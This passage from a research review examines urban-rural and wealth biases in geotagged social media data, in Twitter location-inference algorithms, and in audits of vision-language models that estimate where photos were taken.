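To see whether this matters in practice, Johnson and colleagues repeated an earlier study that ranked places by the happiness of the words in their tweets, then assigned each tweet to its author's home county and ranked the places again. The median county moved only 32 places out of roughly 1,260, but St. Louis County, Missouri, fell from 162nd to 657th. Some of the tweets came from the months after a police officer killed Michael Brown there, and visitors' more cheerful tweets had hidden the residents' mood. Iroquois County, a rural Illinois county on an interstate highway, rose from 479th to 289th once tweets by people driving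 through were removed. Visitors may have little effect on a national average but still badly distort the results for a particular place.

### Who uses a platform, who posts and who shares a location

A person appears in any of these counts only if they use the platform, post on it and attach a location. Each step can exclude more rural people than urban ones.

Surveys measure the first filter best. Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 which platforms they ever use.

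| Platform | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Facebook | 67% | 69% | 76% |
| Instagram | 58% | 54% | 40% |
| TikTok | 43% | 33% | 38% |
| Snapchat | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| Reddit | 27% | 29% | 16% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 21% | 19% | 14% |

Rural Americans are more likely than city residents to use Facebook but less likely to use X and Reddit, so a researcher's choice of platform determines much of the urban-rural balance in the data.

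The effects of these filters multiply, as the example below shows. It starts with 100,000 urban and 100,000 rural adults and uses Pew's figures for X. The shares who post and who attach a location are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them separately for urban and rural users.

| Step | Urban | Rural | Urban-rural ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
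| Use X (21% and 14%) | 21,000 | 14,000 | 1.5 |
| Of these, post (50% and 40%) | 10,500 | 5,600 | 1.9 |
| Of these, share a location (24% and 18%) | 2,520 | 1,008 | 2.5 |

Each filter favors the city by at most 1.5 to 1, but together they produce an urban-to-rural ratio of 2.5. If each urban user also posted twice as often as each rural user, the ratio for posts would be 5. Other combinations would give the same totals, so we can't tell from a count of geotagged posts which filter is responsible. The ratio of 3.5 for Twitter in 2013 is the product of all three.

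*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (Huang and Carley, 2019) examined 41 billion tweets from 20 million users around the world. Only 2.3% of the tweets had a geotag, but 24% of the users had geotagged at least once, which matches the invented figure for the last filter. The share of users who had geotagged ranged from under 3% of those writing in Korean to more than 40% of those writing in Indonesian. It was 29% among people who mainly used an iPhone and 24% among those who mainly used Android. If iPhones are more common in cities, as Rama and colleagues found in Italy, the choice of phone alone would slightly widen the urban-rural gap.

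People who geotag also differ from other users in what they post. Jiang, Thomason and colleagues (2023), in *Geolocated Social Media Posts are Happier*, compared 1.3 million geotagged tweets with a random set of the same size and concluded that people who share their location do not represent a platform's users as a whole. Giving more weight to the few rural users in a sample would correct their share of it, but would not add the views of people who never share a location.

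### Changes to Twitter's data since 2019

On June 18, 2019, Twitter announced that it would remove precise geotagging because most people did not use it. Three days later, after an outcry, it explained that users could still tag a general location, according to the University at Buffalo's *New paper on the removal of precise geotagging in tweets*. Since then, people tagging a location in Twitter's own apps have had to pick a named place, usually a city, from a list of nearby places.

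The loss was smaller than it first seemed, because many of the precise coordinates had never shown where a user was. Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues found in *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (2021) that most tweets with coordinates came from Instagram even before the change. An Instagram post shared on Twitter carries the coordinates of a place the user selected, which may be anywhere in the world. *State of the Geotags* (2017) also reports that bots advertising jobs produced a growing share of public geotags.

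Place tags can be precise enough for studying cities or counties, but they are little use for studying neighborhoods. *Measuring Global Multi-Scale Place Connectivity using Geotagged Social Media Data* (2021) used 1.4 billion geotagged tweets from 2019, of which 87% could be placed in a city or county. In the survey by Kariryaa and colleagues, about 80% of place tags were for a city and fewer than 2% were for anything smaller.

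Access to the data has also shrunk. The Twitter studies in this section relied on free data from the company. In August 2021, Kruspe and colleagues could still download a free 1% sample of all tweets, but Twitter ended this kind of free access in 2023.

As a result, nobody can update most of the old ratios by repeating the original method. The Twitter figures of 3.5 and 5.3 depended on phones adding coordinates automatically, and a new count of place tags would measure a different behavior. Re-estimating Malik and colleagues' neighborhood effects would also require coordinates. Foursquare's ratio of 24.4 depended on people sharing check-ins on Twitter, but in Kruspe and colleagues' one-week sample from August 2021, only 2,034 of 25.8 million tweets came from Foursquare or Swarm.

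Pew's 2026 figures put the urban-rural ratio for using X at 1.5, but they cover only use of the platform, so they can't show whether the gap in geotagged posts has narrowed since 2013. The Flickr ratio is the easiest to re-examine, at least for older photos, because the 15.4 million geotagged American pictures Johnson and colleagues used are in a large public collection that Flickr and Yahoo released in 2014.

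## Controlled experiments on algorithms that locate Twitter users

Algorithms that infer where tweets came from are trained on the minority of tweets that are geotagged, which are disproportionately urban, so they probably don't work equally well everywhere. It is less clear whether more rural data would fix the problem. An experiment can test this more directly than the county regressions could, because a researcher can change only the algorithm's training data. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues ran such an experiment on two published algorithms, one that uses the words of a tweet and one that uses a person's contacts.

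### Predicting a location from words

Priedhorsky, Culotta and Del Valle (2013) introduced the text-based algorithm in *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence*. It learns a probability map for each word and each pair of adjacent words, such as "los angeles", then combines the maps for those that appear in a new tweet. It also uses the user's language setting and the location and time zone in the user's profile.

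A word's map is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, which statisticians call a Gaussian mixture:

g(y) = π₁N₁(y) + π₂N₂(y) + …

Here g(y) is the probability density at the point y, each N is a bump with its own center and width, and the weights π add up to 1. The algorithm fits the bumps and their weights to the places where people used the word in the training tweets. For instance, "Washington" in users' profiles produces one dense cluster around the capital and another in Washington State. Common words can have more bumps than rare ones, and a word that appears fewer than three times has no map.

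To locate a new tweet, the algorithm adds up the maps of its words:

f(y) = δ₁g₁(y) + δ₂g₂(y) + …

The weights δ depend on each word's error in training. In the version that Priedhorsky and colleagues preferred, a word's weight is proportional to 1/e⁴, where e is its average error in kilometers. A word with an average error of 100 km therefore gets 10,000 times the weight of one with an error of 1,000 km, so the most local word in a tweet usually determines the result. Johnson and colleagues used the most probable area on the combined map as the prediction.

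The algorithm locates tweets mainly by place names. In one example from the 2013 paper, it fairly accurately located a tweet sent from near Los Angeles that complained about Barack Obama's golf. But 87% of the estimate came from "angeles ca" and 12% from "ca", both in the user's profile, and almost nothing came from the tweet itself. Place names supplied 83% of the weight for the fifth of tweets that the algorithm located best, and 19% for the fifth it located worst.

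### Predicting a location from contacts

In *That's What Friends Are For*, Jurgens (2013) presented the network-based algorithm. It links two Twitter users if each has mentioned the other in a tweet, since mutual mentions suggest that they talk to each other. It then spreads the known locations of some users through the network in rounds.

In each round, the algorithm places a user whose location is unknown at the geometric median of the user's contacts, which is the contact location with the smallest total distance to the others. Suppose a user has three contacts along a straight road, at 0, 10 and 2,000 kilometers. Their total distances to the other two are 2,010, 2,000 and 3,990 kilometers, so the algorithm places the user at 10 kilometers. An average would have placed the user at 670 kilometers, where none of the contacts lives. The median keeps one distant contact from distorting the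 result, as long as there are enough nearby ones.

The first round can locate only users who have at least one contact with a known location. Each later round also uses the earlier estimates, so it can locate those users' contacts. Jurgens started with known locations for 5.3% of a network of 47.8 million users. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed 45.8 million of them. In tests on users whose locations he had held back, more than half of the predictions were within 10 kilometers of the true location. Johnson and colleagues ran five rounds.

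### The design of the experiments

For the text-based tests, Johnson and colleagues collected 51.2 million geotagged tweets by 1.6 million people in the contiguous United States in October 2014. They trained each model on 30,000 tweets, the number that Priedhorsky and colleagues had found sufficient, and then tested how well it located later tweets by other people.

Johnson and colleagues needed a network that included users with known homes. They began with 99 million tweets from August and September 2015, but could determine homes from coordinates for only 20,000 users, hardly any of them rural. They therefore looked up the locations that users had written in their profiles, which produced a network with 113,000 located users. They trained each model on 24,000 of these users.

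Both algorithms were trained on four kinds of data, which were a random sample, a sample with the same urban and rural shares as the US population, urban data alone and rural data alone. The test data was always a random sample, and neither algorithm received information about which users or tweets were rural. Precision is the percentage of predictions within 100 km of the true location, and recall is the percentage of cases in which the algorithm made a prediction. Recall was about 100% for the text models, so the table shows it only for the network models, in parentheses.

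| Training data | Text: urban tweets | Text: rural tweets | Network: urban users | Network: rural users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample (baseline) | 23.0 ± 3.0% | 9.9 ± 0.4% | 25.7 ± 0.4% (13.1%) | 20.6 ± 1.7% (8.1%) |
| Balanced to match population | 22.1 ± 1.5% | 10.5 ± 0.6% | 20.6 ± 0.8% (12.4%) | 39.2 ± 5.2% (9.5%) |
| Urban only | 27.6 ± 3.0% | 4.9 ± 0.3% | 27.0 ± 3.9% (13.3%) | 5.0 ± 1.9% (9.0%) |
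| Rural only | 5.0 ± 0.5% | 17.9 ± 1.5% | 1.0 ± 0.3% (4.6%) | 59.2 ± 5.3% (8.4%) |

The ranges show how much the results varied over five runs, so they reflect chance differences between training samples but not flaws in the data. With ordinary training data, both algorithms favored cities. The text-based one placed urban tweets correctly 2.3 times as often as rural ones. The network-based one had a smaller gap in precision, but it made predictions for fewer rural users. Johnson and colleagues found similar patterns with thresholds of 20, 50, 200 and 500 km, and when they counted a prediction as correct only if it fell in the right county.

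Balancing had no clear effect on the text model, since the ranges before and after overlap for both urban and rural tweets. But it nearly doubled rural precision in the network model.

### Why balancing does little for the text model

Suppose 100 training tweets contain the word "Franklin", 90 from a city with a well-known Franklin Street and 10 from around a small town called Franklin. The word's map then puts 90% of the probability on the city. If a new tweet contains "Franklin" and no better clue, the algorithm places it in the city, so it misplaces every such tweet from the small town.

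Balancing raised the rural share of the training tweets from 9.0% to 15.0% and cut the urban share from 63.8% to 55.3%. For "Franklin", that would turn 90 city tweets and 10 small-town tweets into about 78 and 17, or a little over 80% and a little under 20%. The small town's probability nearly doubles, but the best guess is still the city, at least if the two clusters are equally compact. Words that people use around only one place don't need balancing, because their tweets are already concentrated there. Balancing therefore helps mainly with words that were nearly tied between places.

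In *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation*, Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2019) tested a rule that assigns every user to the most common country. On English-language tweets from around the world, the rule was right 52% of the time, more often than two of the four trained algorithms in the comparison.

For some purposes, a researcher could avoid the problem by using the whole probability map instead of only its peak. To estimate how many tweets about flu came from each region, the researcher could count each "Franklin" tweet as 0.8 of a tweet from the city and 0.2 of one from the town. If the map's probabilities were accurate, the totals would be about right, although the origin of any particular tweet would still be unknown. Priedhorsky and colleagues designed their algorithm for this kind of use. The regions it gave a 50% chance of containing a tweet's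 true origin did contain it 49.7% of the time. But that figure is a worldwide average, and Johnson and colleagues did not check whether the probabilities are as reliable for rural tweets.

### Why a rural-only text model still falls short

Training on rural tweets alone removes the city's 90 uses of "Franklin", and rural precision rises to 17.9%. This is still below the 23.0% for urban tweets at baseline, and well below the 27.6% for urban tweets after training only on urban data. Johnson and colleagues conclude that something in the algorithm's design prevents it from working as well for rural tweets as for urban ones.

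They suspect that fixed distances are the main cause. Many text-based algorithms divide the country into grid cells of one size, or assume that a word is informative within a set radius. For example, an urban school district might be 10 km across and a rural one 40 km across. If cells are 10 km wide, 16 tweets naming the urban high school's mascot can all fall in one cell and make a strong signal. The rural district covers 16 cells, so 16 tweets naming its mascot might put only one in each, and the algorithm may treat them as noise. A fixed distance that suits cities therefore wastes some of the information in rural tweets, which are already scarcer.

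Johnson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits other algorithms better than the one they used, which adjusts the width of each bump to the data. Instead of a fixed grid, an algorithm can use one in which every cell contains the same number of users, so that rural cells are larger. Of the four algorithms that Mourad and colleagues compared, the one with such a grid did best, placing 22.8% of users within 161 km (100 miles) of home. However, when they gave every city equal weight, it found only 2.0% of the users in an average city, half as many as the best algorithm. They did not compare urban and rural users, but adapting the grid does not seem to be enough to help small places.

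The training data may also have been too sparse. The United States has nearly 2,000 rural counties, compared with about 435 in the study's urban group. If spread evenly, 30,000 tweets would be about 15 per rural county and 69 per urban one. With only 15 tweets from a county, few local names would appear three times, the minimum for a word to have a map. Johnson and colleagues tried up to twice as much training data, and the rural-only model still did worse than the baseline did on urban tweets. But doubling the data gives only about 30 tweets per rural county, so their claim that the disadvantage remains "no matter the training data" is too strong.

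Rural tweets may also contain fewer clues to their location. Johnson and colleagues used a program that links words to Wikipedia articles about geographic subjects, and found 25% more such words per tweet in the most urban counties than in the most rural ones. The algorithm depends heavily on place names, so this could explain much of the gap. The measure may itself favor cities, because a rural diner or creek without an article wouldn't count. Similarly, *PIGEON* (2023) describes an image model that learned from many rural photographs but still made much smaller errors in densely populated places.

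Visitors are another possible cause, which the study does not discuss. Its text-based tests classified a tweet by where it was sent, but the algorithm's strongest clue, the profile location, usually names the sender's home. If a Chicago resident tweets from a lake in rural Wisconsin, the algorithm will probably place the tweet in Chicago, and the error will count against rural precision. In the same research group's earlier study of local posts, non-locals sent 18% of tweets in the most urban counties and 37% in the most rural ones. If the algorithm misplaced all of these, it must have placed about 28% of local people's tweets correctly in urban areas and 16% in rural ones, a ratio of 1.8 instead of the measured 2.3. This estimate is rough because the shares come from a different set of tweets, but it suggests that some of the apparent bias against rural people may come from errors in locating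 visitors.

### Why balancing helps the network model

In the network, 90% of ties between users with known locations connected people in the same kind of county, so adding rural training data mostly affects other rural users. In the text model, by contrast, every tweet containing "Franklin" affects the same map.

About 5% of the study's 113,000 located users were rural, or roughly 5,900 people. The baseline model was trained on about one in five of them and the same proportion of urban users. The balanced model was trained on about three in five of the rural users and one in six of the urban ones. A rural user might have ten contacts among the 113,000, nine of them rural and one in a distant city. At baseline, the algorithm would have the locations of about two of the rural contacts on average, and often none or only one, so the friend in the city could easily determine the prediction. After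 balancing, it would have the locations of about five or six of the nine, and the median would almost always be one of these.

Urban precision fell from 25.7% to 20.6% when Johnson and colleagues added rural users to the training data, although they suggest that extra rural data helps rural users without affecting most urban ones. Precision probably fell because they kept the training set at 24,000 users, so adding rural users meant removing about a quarter of the urban ones. Adding rural users while keeping all the urban ones might have avoided the loss, but they did not test that.

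Precision also covers only the users for whom the algorithm made a prediction. Multiplying precision by recall gives the share of all users whom the algorithm located correctly.

| Training data | Urban users placed correctly | Rural users placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (baseline) | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Balanced to match population | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Urban only | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Rural only | 0.05% | 5.0% |

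Balancing still reverses the rural disadvantage by this measure, but accuracy is very low. The balanced network model correctly placed about one in 27 rural users, while the text model, despite its bias, correctly placed about one in ten rural tweets. Someone who needs equal treatment might choose the network model, as Johnson and colleagues suggest, but it is probably the wrong choice for locating as many rural posts as possible.

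A larger network could solve much of the method's recall problem. In *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks*, Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues tested the same algorithm and eight other network methods on a much larger network of 15.2 million users, and the algorithm made a prediction for 66% of them. A larger network might also change the rural results, because the users a small network misses may be harder to place than the ones it reaches.

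The 59.2% figure for the rural-only model is the least certain. Johnson and colleagues had so few rural users that they trained this model on 6,000 users instead of 24,000, and it made predictions for only 8.4% of rural users. Those users were linked, directly or through others, to someone in the rural training set, so they may be unusually easy to locate.

Profile locations are also a poor substitute for coordinates. Jurgens and colleagues calculated the median, across users, of each user's largest error. For Jurgens's method, this median was 102 km when the known locations came from coordinates and 334 km when they came from profiles matched against Geonames, a large geographical database. It rose to 948 km with a list of cities drawn from Wikipedia, partly because the list lacked some large cities. Johnson and colleagues also used Wikipedia to interpret profiles, though with a different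 tool, so their precision figures are probably lower than the method could achieve with better data. They acknowledge that their ways of establishing true locations may have excluded some groups more than others.

### Adding up the causes of bias

Johnson and colleagues sum up their results in a formula:

algorithmic bias = population bias + structural bias + ε

The last term stands for other factors not yet identified. They did not fit the formula to data, but their results allow a rough test. The table shows the urban-rural gap in precision, in percentage points. A positive number means precision was higher for urban users. The last row compares urban users in the urban-only model with rural users in the rural-only model.

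| Training data | Text model | Network model |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (baseline) | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Balanced to match population | 11.6 | −18.6 |
| Separate urban and rural models | 9.7 | −32.2 |

If balancing removes all the population bias, population bias accounts for 1.5 points of the text model's gap, and structural bias and ε account for the other 11.6. This fits the study's conclusion that the bias is mostly structural. In the network model, population bias would be 23.7 points in favor of cities, and structural bias and ε together would be 18.6 points in favor of rural areas. Balancing replaced the network model's small urban advantage in precision with a large rural one, although the study describes balancing as making that model less biased.

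The split also depends on how the gap is measured. For the text model, separate training reduces the difference by only about a quarter, from 13.1 to 9.7 points. As a ratio, the urban advantage falls from 2.3 to 1.5, which looks like a much larger improvement. An additive equation does not show which measure is right.

A more serious problem is that the experiments treat any bias that remains after the training data change as structural. That remainder may reflect the algorithm's design, but it also includes the effects of sparse data, visitors and a shortage of place names in rural tweets. If fixed distances are to blame, a programmer can change them, but no redesign can find a location in a tweet that contains no clue to it. Separating the causes would require changing one feature of the design while keeping the tweets the same, or comparing urban and rural tweets with equally many place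 names. Johnson and colleagues did neither, so although they have strong evidence that balancing alone can fail for this text algorithm, their evidence that the design is at fault is much weaker.

### Using separate models

Separate urban and rural models gave the best precision for both groups with either algorithm. But using them requires knowing whether a tweet is urban or rural, which is part of what the algorithm is meant to infer. Tweets sent to the wrong model were usually misplaced, with the rural-only text model placing only 5.0% of urban tweets correctly and the urban-only model 4.9% of rural ones.

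A practical system would first need to sort tweets into urban and rural. If this step were right 90% of the time for both groups, and its mistakes fell equally on easy and hard tweets, urban precision would be 0.9 × 27.6% + 0.1 × 5.0%, or about 25%, and rural precision would be 0.9 × 17.9% + 0.1 × 4.9%, or about 17%. Both are better than the baseline. By the same calculation, rural tweets would benefit even if the sorting were right only about 40% of the time, but urban tweets would need about 80%. Since urban tweets are far more numerous, a mediocre sorter would lower overall accuracy while helping rural users. Johnson and colleagues did not build a sorter, so the remedy works only when tweets are already known to be urban or rural, for example in a study limited to rural counties.

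### Accuracy by age and gender

Factors other than geography also make accuracy unequal. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Umashanthi Pavalanathan and Jacob Eisenstein compared three ways of sampling tweets from the ten largest American metropolitan areas between February 2014 and January 2015: geotagged tweets with equal numbers from each area, geotagged tweets balanced to match the population of each county, and tweets by users whose profiles named one of the areas.

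The researchers estimated users' ages and genders from their first names, using the number of babies given each name each year. This method is unreliable for individuals and gives too much weight to the very young and very old, so the differences between samples are more trustworthy than the averages. Users in the profile-based sample were about two years older on average than those in the geotagged samples, and 49.3% were women, compared with 51.5% in the geotagged sample balanced by metropolitan area.

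The location test was simpler than the one Johnson and colleagues used. A standard classifier predicted which of the ten areas a user lived in, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein compared users with similar numbers of messages in the sample, so that groups that tweet more would not have an advantage. Men were easier to locate than women at almost every level of activity, and people over 30 were easier to locate than younger people. The classifier worked best for men over 40. Accuracy stayed below 30% for all groups, even among users with more than 15 messages.

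Accuracy probably differed by age and gender because the groups wrote about different things. Men in their thirties used names strongly associated with one of the ten areas, many of them sports teams, 11.7 times per 10,000 words. Women of the same age used them 5.0 times, and boys under 18 only 2.7 times. Teenagers used more regional slang, but slang was apparently less useful for telling the areas apart. These differences in accuracy cannot come from differences in the number of messages, so it is more plausible that a shortage of place names also explains some of the rural disadvantage.

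Balancing by county hardly changed the estimated age and gender of users, and a pilot comparison found few differences in vocabulary. Johnson and colleagues cite this as a case where balancing did not significantly affect an algorithm, but Pavalanathan and Eisenstein reported accuracy only for the other two samples. All the counties they studied were in large metropolitan areas. Some were thinly populated, such as Haralson County, Georgia, with 100 people per square mile, but the comparison is weak evidence about rural America outside those areas.

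The choice between geotags and profiles made little difference to accuracy among users with similar numbers of messages. But users who geotagged wrote more, which made them easier to locate as a group. Tests that use only geotagged tweets therefore probably overestimate how well an algorithm would work on everyone else.

### How well the results apply today

The tweets in these experiments are more than ten years old, and the urban-rural evidence comes only from the United States, apart from the worldwide comparison by Mourad and colleagues. Mourad and colleagues object that a comparison of just two groups, defined with American government data, is hard to extend to a worldwide system with thousands of possible locations. Johnson and colleagues call their work a case study and say its results may not apply to other cultures.

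Researchers still use the same kinds of clues. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes toward homelessness, had coordinates for fewer than 1% of its posts from X. For the remaining users, it checked the profile first, then places mentioned or tagged in posts, and finally the locations of friends. This method located roughly 80% of users. A combined method may have a smaller or larger rural gap than either of the algorithms that Johnson and colleagues tested, since it usually relies on the profile when the profile names a real town.

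Keeping a network balanced would also take continual work. Jurgens and colleagues found that the number of new posts a trained network model could locate halved every four months, because the people using Twitter kept changing. At that rate, a model would locate only an eighth as many posts after a year. Balancing a network to help rural users would therefore require repeatedly finding new rural users with known locations. These were already scarce in 2015, when Johnson and colleagues could find only 6,000 for training. The text-based algorithm's error rose by only about 6% after four months.

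## Audits of current AI that infers location from photos and text

The algorithms in the 2017 experiment needed a tweet's words or its author's contacts. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can estimate a photo's location from the scene alone. Language models can pick out the places named in a long report and find their coordinates. Most audits of these systems compare rich places with poor ones or famous cities with obscure ones, so they contain much less evidence about the countryside.

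### How a model places a photo

A vision-language model learns from a vast number of images and their accompanying text, so it can associate visible features with places even if nobody trained it specifically to locate photos. The script on a shop sign may narrow the location to a few countries, and road markings, roofs and plants may narrow it further.

In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sorted the clues that models mentioned into 12 categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o most often mentioned roads, street layout, architecture and vegetation. Signs and written language were very helpful, while vegetation was a common but difficult clue. Country roads usually have plenty of vegetation and few signs.

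The evidence a model cites may not be what determined its answer. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of street scenes. The best commercial models rivaled the champions at locating the scenes but were worse at explaining which evidence pointed to the location.

In the 2010s, Johnson and colleagues could retrain their algorithms on more rural tweets, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way. An audit can therefore measure unequal accuracy without showing how much comes from population bias and how much from structural bias.

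Photos also change the problem of visitors, because a photo of a lake gives evidence of the lake's location, not the visitor's home. This is useful for mapping floods, but not for finding out where the photographer lives.

### The FairLocator audit

*AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairLocator, a test with 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities. Half of the images come from the ten most populous cities in each of six countries. The other half come from 60 cities near the top of a world population ranking, with at most two per country. The study ran four models from 2024 three times on each image.

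The table shows how often they named the right city in the worldwide half. "Richer" cities are those among the 50 with the most millionaires.

| Model | Richer cities | Other cities | Over 10 million people | Smaller cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 64.3% | 76.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 61.7% | 68.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.7% | 33.2% | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 20.2% | 7.7% | 19.3% | 6.9% |
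| Average | 48.8% | 41.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |

The average gap is 7.1 percentage points by wealth and 13.9 by population. The abstract gives 12.5 and 17.0, which match the largest gaps for any single model (LLaVA for wealth and Llama for population). It also describes the population comparison as involving "sparsely populated" areas, although all the places compared are large cities.

The table doesn't show clearly whether stronger models treat places more equally. GPT-4o has a larger accuracy gap by population than LLaVA (15.1 points versus 12.4), but a smaller relative gap. It was right 1.2 times as often in the biggest cities as in the others, compared with 2.8 times for LLaVA.

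The better models' distance errors show a similar gap. Gemini's average error was 399 km for richer cities and 806 km for the rest. The averages over all four models are less informative because Huang and colleagues counted "unknown" answers as errors of 20,015 km, the greatest possible distance on Earth. LLaVA's average error was over 10,000 km.

In the half of the test that covers six countries, the models often chose the most famous city. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 131 of its 300 Nigerian guesses (43.7%), although only 30 of the images came from Lagos. Gemini answered "São Paulo" for 60.3% of its Brazilian guesses. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) also found that predictions within South Korea leaned toward core cities.

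An earlier version of the FairLocator paper, *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (2025), gives GPT-4o's accuracy by country, which was 57.0% for American cities and 22.0% for Nigerian ones. If 30 of GPT-4o's 66 correct answers for Nigeria were for Lagos, it correctly placed only 13% of the images from the other nine Nigerian cities.

The cause is probably the same as in the "Franklin" example. If a model can tell that a street is Nigerian but not which city it is in, its best single guess is the Nigerian city with the most photos. This guess works well on web photos, where Lagos is presumably the most common answer, but it fails on a test with equal numbers of photos from ten cities.

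Huang and colleagues also argue that models attribute modern streets to rich countries and rural-looking ones to poorer countries. The evidence for this pattern is weak. They give only a handful of examples, such as a Cape Town street that GPT-4o placed in San Diego, and in one of the rural examples, Gemini placed a Madrid scene in Seville, which is in the same country.

FairLocator can't show how well the models work in rural areas, because every image in its main test comes from a city. Its closest evidence is a separate test of GPT-4o on 50 images of World Heritage sites. The model named the right country for 82% of them and the right city for 64%, about the same as for ordinary streets in the world's largest cities. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sites' fame did not improve accuracy more because many of them are in sparsely populated areas, but they did not compare rural sites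 with urban ones.

### From large cities to smaller towns

Jay and colleagues included much smaller places. They collected 1,602 Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries, choosing the cities from four population classes. The smallest class, from 50,000 to 200,000 inhabitants, supplied 560 of them. The paper does not report accuracy by class, but GPT-4o's results on three sets of images give a rough idea of how accuracy varies with town size.

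| Images | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 60 of the world's largest cities | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Huang and colleagues: the ten largest cities in each of six countries | 90.7% | 40.4% |
| Jay and colleagues: 1,563 cities, 70% of them with under 500,000 people | 82.6% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o identified the country about equally well in the first and last sets, but its accuracy for cities was more than four-fifths lower in the last set. It seems able to identify a country by its appearance but not to tell its smaller towns apart.

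Part of the drop comes from how the studies chose and scored images. Jay and colleagues sampled images up to 10 km from a city's center, where the correct answer may be a suburb or village with another name. Huang and colleagues stayed near the center and used a language model to accept alternative names. But these differences probably can't account for the whole fall from 67% to 12%.

Some of the images taken 10 km from a small city must show open country. GPT-4o described one, from Caucaia in Brazil, as a paved road in an apparently rural area, and placed it within 25 km of its true location. But the sample includes no towns with fewer than 50,000 people, and Jay and colleagues note that Street View covers rural areas less well.

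### Newer models and rural scenes

In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. They grouped the cities into five tiers by annual visitors, from a top tier that includes New York and Tokyo to a "remote" tier that includes Inuvik in northern Canada and Siem Reap in Cambodia. With four fixed views of each location, GPT-5 Mini's average accuracy fell from 76.1% in the top tier to 55.5% in the bottom one, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell from 71.5% to 47.3%.

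Every location is within two miles of a city's center point, so these are not urban-rural gaps. The tiers also differ in wealth, not only fame. All five cities in the top tier are in developed countries, compared with 14 of the 35 in the bottom tier.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the models are substantially biased toward developed regions. With fixed views, five of the six models had clearly larger average errors in developing regions. When the models could look around and move along the street before answering, the difference remained clear for only two. The accuracy results are harder to interpret, because the paper reports a gap of −25.9 points in country accuracy for Gemini 3.0 Flash as a bias toward developed regions. It defines the gap as developed minus developing, so a negative number means the model was more accurate in developing regions.

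Other tests include the countryside. In *LocationAgent*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 photos from China, about half of them urban and half rural or natural. GPT-5 placed 40.3% of the photos within 25 km and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.3%, but the paper does not give separate results for rural scenes. The set also includes only photos that human players had located, which leaves out the least distinctive fields and roads.

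*From Pixels to Places* (2025), which tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares types of scenes most directly. The models made smaller errors on outdoor urban scenes with signs and landmarks than on rural, natural and indoor images. Similarly, *GT-Loc* (2025) found that a specialized model's errors tended to be larger where fewer people live.

*From Pixels to Places* attributes the rural errors to a lack of identifiable features, but a different system design may reduce them. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) presents a specialized system that compares ground-level photos with aerial images, which cover farmland as well as cities. The aerial images brought large improvements in rural areas with few ground photos. The system could locate both rural and urban scenes to within 200 meters, while Gemini generally gave coarser estimates. Many rural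 scenes evidently contain enough information to locate them if the system has something to compare them with.

None of these tests compares older and newer models on the same urban and rural images, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. *GeoLocSFT* (2025) introduced MR40k, a set of 40,000 street-level images from places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, because existing tests leaned toward landmarks and dense cities. Running several generations of models on MR40k and a matching urban set would give a much clearer answer.

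### Where the training and test images come from

Photo collections have geographic gaps similar to those in Wikipedia and OSM. According to *X Marks the Spot* (2026), Africa accounts for 4.0% of the images in OSV-5M, a standard training set for specialized location models, and under 2% of each of two training sets from Flickr. YFCC4k, a common test set, has a similar imbalance, with 77% of its locations in North America and Europe and 1.7% in Africa, so a model could fail on every African image and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.

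Volunteers' choices also affect newer tests. *GeoContext* (2026) uses street images from Mapillary, a volunteer project, and reference points from Wikidata. Mapillary's coverage is dense in Western Europe and North America and thin where there are few contributors. Wikidata is biased toward places notable enough for an encyclopedia, and the test is unlikely to include a place with no coverage in English. The test is therefore most likely to omit the places where a model is most likely to make mistakes.

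Overlap between training and test images can also inflate scores. Li and colleagues tested two small models built to reason about locations. These models place 40% to 60% of photos within 25 km on public tests, but they placed only 13% and 21% of the new Chinese photos within that distance.

Huang and colleagues suspect that unbalanced training data cause the regional gaps, and they propose comparing Chinese and American models on Chinese cities. Li and colleagues' results come close to such a comparison. Seed-1.6-Vision, from the Chinese company ByteDance, where several of the authors work, named the right city for 58.0% of the photos, compared with 48.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.3% for GPT-5. These results fit the training-data explanation, but the models differ in much more than their training data, and Seed was the least accurate of the three within 1 km.

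Accuracy depends on the kind of photo as well as the place. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a set of images resembling social media photos, GPT-4.1 placed 61% within 1 km of their true location. IDEFICS, an open model whose training data include Wikipedia, never exceeded 5%. Huang and colleagues also tested their own unpublished photos from six cities. GPT-4o's accuracy on those from Shanghai was 93.3%, compared with 36.7% on Street View images of the city. Tests on Street View may therefore understate how well models can locate the photos people post.

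### The effect of people in a photo

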